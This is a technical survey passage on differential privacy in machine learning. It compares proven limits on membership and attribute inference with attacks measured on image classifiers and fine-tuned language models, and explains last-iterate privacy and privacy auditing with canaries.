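Developers usually set the noise from a target epsilon, then convert that epsilon into a limit on attack success. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the developer sets that limit first, and a program searches for the smallest noise multiplier that keeps the best attacker within it.

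The program uses a numerical accountant's distributions of the run's privacy loss with and without the record. The highest advantage is the probability of a positive loss with the record minus the probability without it. To find the highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, the program looks up the threshold that the loss exceeds in 1% of runs without the record, then calculates how often the loss exceeds it with the record. Each evaluation takes about half a second, and the whole search takes about a minute for a run of 10,000 steps.

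For a run of that length with a sampling rate of 0.001, choosing the noise to meet a target advantage reduced the noise by a factor of up to 3.5. When Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, choosing the noise to meet a target true positive rate raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points at the same stated risk.

As with a tighter accountant, the gain in accuracy comes from adding less noise, so the model leaks more. This is reasonable if the target was the protection the developer wanted, but not if the target was too loose and the developer was relying on the extra noise for protection.

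Choosing advantage as the target is also risky because two mechanisms with the same advantage can have very different true positive rates at low false positive rates. With a target advantage of 0.5, switching from the usual method could raise the attacker's true positive rate by about 30 percentage points at a false positive rate of 10%. That figure is for a mechanism designed to perform badly, and the increase can be much smaller for Gaussian noise. Kulynych and colleagues nevertheless recommend limiting the true positive rate at a chosen low false positive rate. They leave open which rate to choose and whether a value such as 5% would satisfy data protection law.

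### Attacks other than membership inference

An attacker may already know that someone is in the data and want to learn something else about them. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same trade-off curve also limits these attacks. An attacker who would succeed with probability b without the run's output succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(b) with it, where f is the run's trade-off curve. This bound is also the highest true positive rate of a membership attack whose false positive rate is b.

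At μ = 1, an attacker who could guess a person's diagnosis 10% of the time could therefore raise that to at most 39%. A baseline of 0.01% could rise to at most 0.33%. At any baseline, the gain in percentage points is at most the highest membership advantage.

The state-level data from the 2020 US census have an epsilon of 10.6 at a delta of one in ten billion. Under the usual conversion from epsilon, someone inferring an attribute could gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline. The limit is 73 points with an earlier method based on Rényi divergence, and 52 with the full curve. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview with two of the researchers, describes a Gaussian example in which the risk falls from 99% to 26%.

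The baseline has to include everything the attacker already knows about the target. Someone reconstructing a photo of a car, for instance, may already know the car's colour. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues demonstrate attacks on DP-SGD that exceed an earlier limit of the same form, because that limit was derived for an attacker with no specific knowledge of the target. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safe by choosing too low a baseline.

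Cherubin and colleagues obtain a separate limit on the success of attribute inference by measuring how much a record's gradient changes when only the sensitive attribute changes. On two tabular datasets, this limit was much lower than the one for membership inference. But it depends on the training data, so publishing it could reveal whether someone's record was used in training.

### What to report

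*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* proposes publishing a μ that is safe for the whole curve, as described earlier, and checking how closely the Gaussian curve fits. The measure of fit, regret, is the smallest distance the true trade-off curve must move both down and to the left to lie entirely on or below the reported one. If regret is below 0.01, the reported μ overstates the highest advantage by at most two percentage points.

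As a rule of thumb, the fit is this good for any DP-SGD run with at least 400 steps and a noise multiplier of at least 2. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.614, below that threshold, so a μ for that model would need checking.

Gaussian differential privacy describes some mechanisms poorly. A survey with randomized answers and an epsilon of 1 needs a μ of at least 1.23. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that μ limits an attacker to finding 3.2% of the members, but the true limit is 0.27%. If an analyst knows only one pair of epsilon and delta, with a nonzero delta, no finite μ is guaranteed to hold, because the mechanism might reveal a record outright with probability delta. In such cases the paper recommends publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the curve, together with epsilon at a fixed delta.

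### The case for keeping epsilon

An attacker with an AUC of 0.76 can still be right about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose it tests a million members and a million non-members, each in a separate game against a run with μ = 1, and accepts a false positive rate of only one in 100,000. At worst, it correctly flags about 550 members and wrongly flags about 10 non-members, so 98% of those flagged are members. The AUC is moderate because almost everyone goes unflagged.

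At this false positive rate, an advantage limit of 0.383 is almost useless because it allows the attacker to find 38% of the members, about 700 times the true maximum. The epsilon of 4.38, which was very misleading about AUC, allows 0.081%, about one and a half times the true maximum. A small delta also rules out some failures that barely change average measures. A mechanism that publishes one record in a thousand has an advantage of 0.001 and an AUC of 0.5005, yet it exposes a thousand people in a dataset of a million. Requiring delta to be at most 0.00001 excludes such a mechanism, whatever the epsilon.

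Unlike an epsilon with δ = 0, μ sets no fixed limit on the ratio of true to false positives, which can keep rising as the false positive rate falls. In *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and Honkela (2026) calculate that at μ = 1 this ratio can reach 9 at a false positive rate of 1%, 18 at 0.1% and 55 at 0.001%. For organisations whose rules use epsilon with δ = 0, they suggest a μ of one-fifth of the permitted epsilon, or one-third if rare events can be ignored. With the one-fifth rule, an epsilon of 1 becomes a μ of 0.2, which keeps the AUC below 0.56, whereas an epsilon of 1 by itself allows 0.73. The conversion is this strict because it has to keep the ratio low even for an attacker who makes very few accusations.

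## Attack success measured at different privacy budgets

Attacks on privately trained models usually do much worse than the proven limits allow. An epsilon of 8 permits an AUC of up to 0.9997. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) tested four attacks on image classifiers trained at that epsilon, and none had an AUC above 0.51. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on the output of a language model fine-tuned on private records. When training added no noise, the best attack reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 on three of the four datasets. At an epsilon of 4, no attack on this model's output exceeded 0.60.

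| Study | Data and model | What the attacker sees | Attack | Epsilon | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and Bindschaedler | CIFAR-10 photos, Wide-ResNet | Answers to queries | Four standard attacks | 0.1 | 0.49–0.50 | not reported |
| | | | | 0.5 | 0.48–0.50 | not reported |
| | | | | 1 | 0.48–0.50 | not reported |
| | | | | 8 | 0.48–0.51 | not reported |
| Sun and colleagues | Unusual texts, Llama-3.2-1B | Synthetic text | Best of 32 signals | no noise | 0.55–0.83 | 4–61% |
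| | | | | 4 | 0.52–0.60 | 2–18% |
| | | | | 2 | 0.55–0.63 | 4–13% |
| | | | | 1 | 0.55–0.65 | 4–13% |
| | | | | 0.5 | 0.54–0.65 | 4–16% |
| Sun and colleagues | Randomly chosen texts, Llama-3.2-1B | Synthetic text | Best of 32 signals | no noise | 0.59–0.81 | not reported |
| | | | | 4 | 0.53–0.55 | not reported |

The image ranges cover three ways of training the classifier, and the text ranges cover several datasets and attackers with different amounts of background knowledge.

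### Image classifiers

Bao and Bindschaedler tested whether 11 published improvements to private training hold up, and ran the attacks as a side experiment. They trained classifiers on 30,000 images and held out others as non-members. One classifier used plain DP-SGD, and two used variants that train on several altered copies of each image. The attacks could only query the finished model. One was the likelihood-ratio attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which trains other models to estimate what score a record should get when it is in the training data and when it isn't.

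All 48 AUCs fell between 0.48 and 0.51. The values below 0.5 are of little use to an attacker, since reversing every guess of an attack with an AUC of 0.48 only raises the AUC to 0.52.

Bao and Bindschaedler suggest that even an epsilon of 8 may give meaningful protection, but they warn that a stronger attack, or one that can read the model's parameters, might change that conclusion. Caution is also warranted because the guarantee at ε = 8 doesn't rule out a successful attack, whereas at ε = 0.1 it keeps the AUC below about 0.525. In their main experiments, test accuracy with plain DP-SGD rose from 32% at ε = 0.1 to 72% at ε = 8, yet the attacks scored the same on both models. The second model had clearly learned far more from its data, so either the extra learning revealed almost nothing about individual images, or these attacks were too weak to detect what it revealed. An attack on a model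 trained without noise would have helped to tell which, but the comparison doesn't include one.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* tests the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10 models trained with different amounts of noise. Clipping the gradients without adding noise already made the attack much less effective, although clipping alone gives no finite epsilon. Very small amounts of noise were an effective defence even where the proven epsilon was very large, so epsilon was a poor guide to whether the attack would work, at least in these experiments.

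Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy*, attacked models that were much easier targets. They trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes, so that the models would overfit, and used budgets from 2 to 500. Their results don't belong in the table because their epsilon comes from Pufferfish privacy, a framework in which the designer chooses which secret to protect. Here the secret was whether cats made up 10.000% or 10.004% of the images, a difference of two images in 50,000. Their budget also limits a Rényi divergence at order 16, averaged over the random choice of batches. A budget of 500 there is therefore not an epsilon of 500 for one person's record, and a low AUC would not show that differential privacy works at ε = 500.

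### Synthetic text from a fine-tuned language model

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, on small collections (604 to 5,102 records) of hospital discharge summaries, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU laws. The model wrote synthetic records, and the attacker saw only those. For each setting, the team produced 100 synthetic datasets, with the target record in the training data for about half of them. The attacker scored how closely the synthetic text resembled the target, using 32 signals such as shared phrases and closeness in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie near each other.

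Most of the targets were outliers, texts whose embeddings lay unusually far from the rest. Without noise, the best attack on the EU laws found 61% of the members while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the non-members. For randomly chosen posts about side effects, the AUC was about 0.81, as high as for the outliers. The discharge summaries were harder to attack. Their AUC was at most 0.64 for outliers but reached 0.77 for patients with at least eight of the recorded conditions.

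Noise removed most of the attack's advantage over random guessing. Averaged over the four datasets, the attack's AUC on outliers dropped from roughly 0.8 to 0.6, according to the team's summary, and its AUC on randomly chosen texts dropped to about 0.54 at ε = 4.

Sun and colleagues conclude that membership can still be inferred above chance at every budget they tested, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The AUCs don't fall as epsilon does, and the highest, 0.65, occur at epsilons of 1 and 0.5, not at 4. Each published AUC also comes from the best of 32 signals, chosen after seeing which one worked. With about 50 synthetic datasets of each kind, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the best of many signals can easily reach 0.6 by chance. The published confidence intervals are only about ±0.01, but, as the team points out, they account only for the random choice of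 non-members.

On three of the four datasets, the best signal scored an AUC of 0.63 or more, which is above the proven limit. The team set delta to one divided by the square of the number of records. With Gaussian noise, an epsilon of 0.5 at such a small delta limits the AUC to about 0.53, or about 0.56 in this game, where another record takes the target's place. No attack's true AUC can exceed that limit if the guarantee holds. A fault in the private training could explain these scores, but the selection of signals is a simpler explanation.

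An attack that combined the 32 signals by cross-validation supports this reading. It never scored a record it had learned from. Without noise, it still reached 0.76 to 0.79 on outliers in the side-effect posts and the EU laws. With noise, it typically scored between 0.44 and 0.57, but it reached 0.63 and 0.64 in two tests on financial news at ε = 4.

The team also tested EPSVec, a method that leaves the language model unchanged and steers its output with a single noisy vector computed from the private data. The best AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.63 both without noise and at ε = 0.5. If those values reflected real leakage, adding that much noise should have reduced them.

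### Why the attacks fall so far short of the limit

Part of the gap comes from the conversion. For Gaussian noise, an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of about 1.7, which limits the AUC to about 0.88 instead of 0.9997. That limit is still far above 0.51.

The attacker who could reach an AUC of 0.88 is targeting a record whose gradient has the full clipped length and the same direction at every step. The gradient of a typical cat photo shrinks as the model learns to recognise cats and its error on the photo falls. If the gradient were only a tenth of the clipping limit throughout training, μ would be about 0.17, and even an attacker who saw every update could not exceed an AUC of about 0.55.

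Real attackers also know less than the attacker in the proofs. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues study the attacker mentioned earlier, who knows the pool of candidates but not which half was used. Attackers in typical experiments are in a similar position, because the model is trained on half of a public benchmark. The paper defines "practical membership privacy" with the same kind of inequality as differential privacy, except that the probabilities also average over which other records were in the training data. The usual limit on the attacker's accuracy then holds with ε̃, the parameter of this weaker guarantee, in place of ε.

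A counting example shows how much this averaging can matter. Suppose that 1,000 of the 2,000 people in a pool, including the target, would answer yes to some question. A random 1,000 people from the pool take part, and the publisher releases the number of yeses with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25. If an attacker knows the other 999 participants' answers and knows that the target's replacement would answer no, they only have to tell whether the count is one higher with the target. Their best AUC is 0.998. For an attacker who knows only the pool, the count has a standard deviation of about 11 across random draws, while the target's presence raises the expected count by only 0.5. This attacker's best AUC is 0.513, and it would be the same without the added noise.

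Lowy and colleagues calculate the effect for the exponential mechanism, which picks one item from a list and favours items that fit the data well. For certain pools, ε̃ is as small as ε/75. An epsilon of 7.5 permits almost perfect attacks in the worst case, but for these pools ε̃ can be as low as 0.1, and the attacker is then right at most 52.5% of the time. The factor of 75 depends on the pool, and the protection disappears as the attacker learns more about who took part. In a dataset of one person, there is nobody else to be uncertain about, so the two definitions become essentially the same.

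Ignorance of the other records can't fully explain the low AUCs. The attackers in the experiments on synthetic text didn't know the other training records either, and they reached an AUC of 0.83 without noise. A count is a single number to which everyone contributes in the same way, but a fine-tuned language model can reproduce a distinctive phrase that only one training record contained, and uncertainty about the other records doesn't hide that phrase.

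The noise hides details of individual records much more than patterns that many records share. In the earlier example of a DP-SGD step, a batch held about 600 records, no record could move the sum of gradients by more than 4, and the noise had a standard deviation of 16. If all 600 gradients contribute 1 in the same direction, they sum to 600, and the noise hardly matters. A detail that appears in only one record contributes at most 4, a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. A model trained on cat photos therefore learns what cats have in common but mostly fails to learn what is peculiar to one photo, so an attack that looks for unusually low error on members has little to detect.

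*Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021) found that attacks on models trained on brain scans were more accurate when the gap between training and test performance was larger. Training with DP-SGD greatly reduced attack accuracy but also made the models much worse at their task. Similarly, in Jayaraman and Evans's comparison of accounting rules, the models for which attacks identified no training members had learned almost nothing. Low attack success is most reassuring when the model is also accurate, as the better image classifiers at ε = 8 were.

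### What an AUC near 0.5 can hide

Suppose an attack on a model trained on 30,000 people's records identifies 300 of them with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, which is indistinguishable from the results for the image classifiers in a table with two decimal places. Its advantage is only 0.01. The problem would be visible in the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be 1.1%, eleven times what guessing gives. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) evaluates its attacks on several defences, including DP-SGD, by AUC and advantage, so it could miss a group this small.

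Sun and colleagues mixed outliers and randomly chosen records from the EU laws and tested the attack on each group against the same non-members. Without noise, the attack found 50% of the outliers at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 12% of the random records. The AUCs for the two groups differed by 0.07, which was not statistically significant. Someone who looked only at AUC would have concluded that the groups were about equally exposed.

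They repeated the test on the posts about side effects at ε = 4. This time the attack's AUC was 0.13 higher on the outliers than on the random records, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.24. But at a false positive rate of 5%, the attack found only 7% of the outliers and 3% of the random records, where guessing would find 5% of each. Unusual records may therefore get less protection than ordinary ones, though this attacker could not have confidently identified any record as training data. The team ran this test only on two settings where an earlier comparison had already shown a gap, so it doesn't establish a general pattern.

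A low attack AUC doesn't imply a small epsilon. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a software package for privacy tests, runs two versions of the likelihood-ratio attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The "online" version trains some of its comparison models on the target record. The "offline" version, which takes less compute, trains all of them without it.

| Version | AUC | Empirical epsilon |
|---|---|---|
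| Online | 0.607 | 2.37 |
| Offline | 0.530 | 1.11 |

The empirical epsilon is the lower bound on epsilon implied by the attack's success, here with 95% confidence. By the shortcut for small epsilons, an AUC of 0.53 would suggest an epsilon of about 0.12. The same attack gives an empirical epsilon of 1.11, because at some thresholds its true positives outnumber its false positives by more than a smaller epsilon would allow. The AUC gives these thresholds very little weight.

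The difference between the two rows is just as important. Anyone who ran only the offline attack would have reported an AUC close to guessing, although a better-equipped attacker would have done better. Weaker attacks also understated the risk in the experiments on synthetic text. For outliers among the posts about side effects, with no noise, two earlier attacks reached 0.63 and 0.74, while the best of the 32 signals reached 0.80.

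Measuring true positive rates at low false positive rates avoids the averaging but needs a lot of data. With 50 non-members, a false positive rate of 5% allows two false alarms, and the 18% in the table corresponds to about nine members out of 50. A rate of 0.1% can't be measured with so few non-members. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses that rate and tests 500 planted records on each of 64 models. If half of the records are left out of each model, there are 16,000 tests of non-members, which allows 16 false alarms.

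Unlike these measures, the separate AUC that Knolle and colleagues calculate for each patient shows who is at risk. But it requires training many models, and some patients can appear exposed by chance. With 50 models trained on a patient's record and 50 trained without it, the standard error is again about 0.06, so the highest AUC among 10,000 patients with no exposure would be around 0.7. A credible list of exposed patients therefore requires more models, or a second set of models to retest the patients with high AUCs.

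The same problem affects one of the main results on synthetic text. Sun and colleagues scored each record's vulnerability as its average attack score when it was a member minus its average when it was not. The most vulnerable tenth of records held about 40% of all the positive vulnerability when training included noise, compared with about 30% without noise. They read this as a sign that privacy noise leaves the remaining risk concentrated on a few people, though they call the evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive".

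Random error alone would produce a figure like that. If nobody were vulnerable and every score were a random draw from a bell curve centred at zero, the top tenth of scores would make up about 44% of the sum of the positive scores. Random error would also explain why the records at the top changed from one setting to another, and why none of five attributes, including length and unusualness, reliably predicted which records they would be. The team infers that the risk depends on the release and has to be tested each time. These findings may also mean that, once there is noise, the scores contain too little signal to rank people.

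### The same budget with different training settings

In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared models that had the same epsilon and delta but different batch sizes, numbers of steps and learning rates. According to Bao and Bindschaedler, these models differed significantly in how much they leaked in practice. One developer's model can therefore be easier to attack than another's even if both truthfully state an epsilon of 4.

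The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, is the clearest case because it doesn't enter the privacy calculation. With a learning rate of zero, the final model would be identical to the starting model and would reveal nothing about the data, but the privacy accountant would compute the same epsilon as with any other learning rate. Epsilon limits what the noisy gradients can reveal, and the learning rate affects how much of that ends up in the model.

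Epsilon depends on batch size and the number of steps, but a developer can change both and then adjust the noise to restore the original epsilon. The limit on worst-case attack success stays about the same. The risk to an ordinary record can still change, because the new settings also affect how closely the model fits its training data. A team that measures a low attack AUC on one model therefore can't assume the same result for another model with the same epsilon.

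These experiments also provide little evidence about composition itself. A direct test would attack models from training runs of different lengths, with the sampling rate and noise multiplier fixed so that every step had the same epsilon. None of the experiments in the table does this. They fix the epsilon for the whole run and choose the noise to match, so a longer run gets more noise at each step, which cancels the effect the test should measure. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* instead varies the noise and the clipping limit.

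With a sampling rate of 0.01 and a noise multiplier of 1, the central-limit formula gives a maximum attack AUC of about 0.54 after 100 steps, 0.62 after 1,000 and 0.82 after 10,000. Because these are upper limits, an attack on ordinary photos might stay near 0.5 throughout without contradicting the theory. Testing whether leakage grows at this rate would require a target record whose gradient is as large as clipping allows, and an attacker who can use the evidence from every step.

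## What the attacker sees: every step or only the final model

A company that releases a trained model usually publishes only the final parameters or the answers to queries, not the intermediate versions. Composition rules still count the privacy loss of every noisy update, as if outsiders had seen them all. The resulting epsilon is valid for the final model, because that model is computed from the updates, but it may be higher than necessary.

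Hiding the updates doesn't always reduce the membership inference risk. Suppose that in the earlier run of 100 steps with a μ of 0.1 each, the target record pushes the parameters equally far in the same direction at every step. The final parameters are the starting point plus the sum of the updates. In that sum, the target's push is 100 times as large as in one step and the noise is √100 = 10 times as large, so μ is 10 × 0.1 = 1. Composing the 100 steps also gives a μ of 1, so the highest AUC is 0.76 whether the attacker sees every update or only the final parameters.

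### Convex losses

The final model can reveal less if later steps shrink the effect of earlier ones. Suppose each step first pulls the parameters 1% of the way back towards a fixed point, then adds the target's push and new noise. After 500 steps, less than 1% of the first push remains, while the newest noise is at full strength. An attacker can undo the pull and recover all the evidence from the full sequence of updates, but not from the final parameters alone.

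| Steps | Mu, every step seen | Highest AUC | Mu, final model only | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.588 | 0.32 | 0.588 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 0.96 | 0.752 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.987 | 1.41 | 0.841 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | above 0.9999 | 1.41 | 0.841 |

In real training, such a pull can come from the shape of the loss, the function that training minimises. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, possibly with a flat bottom. A strongly convex loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. If two runs start at different points on the same strongly convex loss and use the same small step size, gradient descent moves them closer together.

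Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, prove that the privacy loss then levels off. They consider gradient descent that uses all n records at every step, on a loss that is strongly convex and smooth (its slope never changes abruptly). With the minimum curvature and the largest effect of one record on the gradient sum both set to 1, the Rényi divergence at order α after K steps is at most

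constant × α/(σ²n²) × (1 − e^(−ηK/2)),

where η is the step size and σ sets the noise. Composition gives a limit that grows in proportion to K. Here the last factor never exceeds 1, and with a step size of 0.01 it reaches 0.99 after about 920 steps.

The proof tracks the distributions of the parameters with and without the record during training. The record's gradient pushes the two distributions apart at a limited rate, while the noise reduces the difference between them. The noise has a stronger effect as the distributions move apart, until the two effects balance. The result is tight because the divergence grows this way for some losses and datasets.

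Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the need for strong convexity and allowed random batches. They assume instead that the program keeps the parameters inside a convex region of diameter D. If no record's gradient is longer than L, the Rényi divergence after T steps is at most about

αL²/(n²σ²) × min(T, Dn/(Lη)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient. Up to a constant factor, no better limit is possible for a wide range of settings.

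The second quantity in the minimum is the number of steps one record takes to push two runs to opposite ends of the region. In a batch of b records, the target record can move the parameters by at most ηL/b, and it enters the batch with probability b/n. The average movement per step is therefore at most ηL/n, and covering a distance D takes Dn/(Lη) steps.

The proof assumes nothing about the steps before the last Dn/(Lη) except that they leave the two runs at most D apart. The noise in the remaining steps must mask both this gap and the record's further contributions. Adding earlier steps doesn't change the argument, so it doesn't raise the limit.

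Levelling off can take a long time. With 10,000 records, D = L = 1 and a step size of 0.1, it takes on the order of 100,000 steps, or 1,000 passes through the data in batches of 100. For strongly convex losses, the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of records.

These results cover models such as logistic regression, but not neural networks, whose losses have many valleys. Near the ridge between two valleys, the small effect of one record can decide which valley a run ends up in, and later steps then drive the runs with and without that record further apart. Altschuler and Talwar conclude that a similar result for such losses would need new techniques, if it is true at all.

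### Losses that store the whole run

It isn't true for all losses. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a non-convex loss for which the final model reveals as much as all the steps together. The model has one parameter, and the loss uses that parameter's larger digits as memory. At each step, the gradient does the following:

1. It splits the parameter into a stored total, in multiples of ten, and the latest noisy value.
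2. It calculates how strongly the noisy value suggests that the target record is present.
3. It adds this score to the stored total, scaled up so that later noise can't overwrite it, and erases the noisy value.

By the end, the parameter holds the total score of the best possible attack on the full sequence of updates. Clipping limits what any one record can contribute, so the construction spreads the change over a huge number of records. Annamalai simulated 5,000 runs on a dataset of 10 billion zeros and 5,000 on the same dataset with a single 1 added, for proven epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 10. The attack on the final parameter gave empirical epsilons that matched the proven ones, though these are estimates without confidence limits.

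A proof that hiding the updates improves privacy must therefore assume something about the loss. Nobody would train a useful model with Annamalai's loss, and the result leaves open whether ordinary neural networks have some property that makes their final models more private.

### The last-iterate heuristic

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, propose an estimate for ordinary networks. They calculate what the final model would reveal if every loss were linear, so that each record's gradient stayed the same throughout training. The final model then depends on the target only through the number of times the run used it. Measured in units of the clipping limit, the attacker sees one number, distributed as

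Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) with the record, and N(0, σ²T) without it.

Here Binomial(T, q) is the number of batches that contained the record, and N(0, σ²T) is the accumulated Gaussian noise. Standard accounting software can convert this pair of distributions into an epsilon.

If the loss is linear and the attacker sees only the final model, the highest AUC for the earlier run (10,000 steps, sampling rate 0.01, noise multiplier 1) is 0.76 instead of 0.82, and epsilon at a delta of 0.00001 is about 4.5 instead of 6.2. The attack by Agrawal and colleagues that adds up the updates has the same AUC, because the final model reveals only that sum.

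The difference is larger for small batches. Steinke and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned Google's language model Gemma 2 on a dataset of conversations, then attacked the final models.

| Model | Batch size | Proven epsilon | Heuristic epsilon | Empirical epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
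| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The classifiers were all 78% to 80% accurate, and the language models were about equally good at predicting text. Developers usually choose large batches because they give a lower proven epsilon. Steinke and colleagues suggest that large batches may not be necessary for privacy, since batch size had little effect on either the heuristic or the measured leakage. But a developer who used smaller batches with Gemma 2 could guarantee only an epsilon of 26. The heuristic epsilon of 6 is a prediction about attacks, and is a guarantee only if the loss is linear.

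Steinke and colleagues also looked for cases where the heuristic underestimates the leakage. The simplest uses a regulariser, a term in the loss that depends on the parameters but not on the data. The regulariser can be chosen to erase the previous parameters at every step, so that the final model contains only the last update. Because the heuristic counts the noise from every step, it can predict less leakage for a long run than for a single step, and in those cases its estimate is too low.

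With a milder regulariser, which halves the parameters at each step, the heuristic underestimates epsilon only slightly. With three steps, a sampling rate of 0.1 and a noise multiplier of 1, the heuristic gives an epsilon of 2.22 at a delta of one in a million, while the true value is at least 2.27. In a wider search over such settings, the heuristic was never more than about 3% too low.

It fails completely in other examples. In one, the regulariser moves each parameter's value into the next parameter and multiplies it by a huge number, so later noise can't hide it. The final model contains a readable record of every step, and the true epsilon is close to the epsilon that composition gives. Another example uses maliciously chosen training data instead of a regulariser, with the same effect. Steinke and colleagues consider all of these examples too contrived to occur in practice.

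### How an audit works

The empirical epsilons in the table come from audits, which test a training procedure by attacking it. The basic version has six steps:

1. Choose a dataset and a canary, a planted record that should be easy to detect, such as a blank image or a photo with the wrong label.
2. Train many models with the canary and many without it, using new random noise each time.
3. Give each model a score, for example its error on the canary.
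4. Use some of the models to choose a threshold, then set them aside.
5. Apply the threshold to the remaining models and count the false positives and the missed canaries.
6. Put upper confidence limits on both error rates and convert them to an epsilon.

The last step uses the cautious attacker's limit from the definition of differential privacy:

empirical ε = ln( (1 − missed-canary rate − δ) / false positive rate ).

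Suppose the attack flags 100 of 200 models trained with the canary and 4 of 200 trained without it. The raw rates, 50% and 2%, give an empirical epsilon of 3.2. But with 95% confidence, the true positive rate could be as low as 42.9% and the false positive rate as high as 5.0%, which lowers the estimate to 2.1.

The number of models also limits the empirical epsilon, so a small value may be the result of a small experiment. Even an attack that makes no mistakes on 200 models of each kind gives an empirical epsilon of only about 4.0, because the true false positive rate could still be 1.8%. With 5,000 of each, the maximum is about 7.2.

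Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, describe two common shortcuts that raise the empirical epsilon. In one of them, which many auditors use, the best threshold is chosen on the same models used to measure the error rates, so the choice partly reflects chance. When Modi and colleagues used separate models for each, the empirical epsilon often fell by a factor of 3 to 10.

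The other shortcut assumes that the trade-off curve is Gaussian. In the example with 400 models, the limits of 42.9% and 5.0% correspond to a μ of about 1.46, which converts to an epsilon of 6.8 at a delta of 0.00001. The direct calculation gave 2.1 from the same counts. If the curve is Gaussian, 6.8 is the better answer, because the direct calculation leaves out the tail, which the auditor never measured. But random batches and hidden updates can produce curves that aren't Gaussian, and 6.8 then has no formal confidence level.

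### Audits that see every step

Composition gives a realistic limit for an attacker who sees every update and controls the target's gradient. *Adversary Instantiation*, by Milad Nasr and others, reported the first audit to reach the proven limit. Its attacker controlled the whole training process, including the dataset, the order of the batches and the training settings, according to *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024).

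In 2023, Nasr and another team nearly reached the limit with a less powerful attacker, who no longer needed to control the data or the settings but still had to see the intermediate models. This attacker inserted a chosen gradient into the training steps, rather than planting a record, and measured how far each noisy update pointed in that direction. The team audited single steps and used composition to calculate the result for the whole run.

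These audits needed thousands of training runs. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed in 2023 that one run can be enough if it contains many canaries. Each canary is included or left out by a separate coin flip, so a run with 5,000 canaries is like 5,000 membership games played at once. The auditor guesses which canaries were included and converts the number of correct guesses into an epsilon.

Agrawal and colleagues extract more information from the same kind of run by keeping each canary's score instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess. The score is the sum from their attack described earlier, divided by the square root of the number of steps. The auditor fits one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to the rest, then calculates the smallest epsilon consistent with the uncertainty in both curves.

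The test used a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for 2,500 steps with batches of 4,096. Each of the 5,000 canaries was a gradient along a single parameter, with the maximum length that clipping allows. Including them lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. At a proven epsilon of 8, the method gave an empirical epsilon of 6.65, compared with 3.33 for the 2023 one-run method and 4.70 for a later method that also relies on guesses. Across the privacy budgets tested, the method's empirical epsilon was between 63% and 84% of the proven value.

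The 95% confidence level depends on the scores being Gaussian and on the real photos adding almost nothing to the canaries' scores. Agrawal and colleagues checked the second assumption against 500 simulations without photos. The excluded canaries' scores matched the simulated ones except in the extreme tails, where there was little data.

With their settings, the noise in a score has a standard deviation of about 2.62, and including the canary raises the average score by √2,500 × 0.082, or about 4.1. A random included canary therefore scores higher than a random excluded one about 86% of the time, which is an AUC of about 0.86. In the experiments on ordinary photos described earlier, attacks on classifiers with the same proven epsilon had AUCs of at most 0.51. The full trade-off curve allows an AUC of about 0.88, so composition can explain very little of the gap between 0.88 and 0.51. Most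 of the gap comes from what the attacker can see and which record they target.

### Audits that see only the final model

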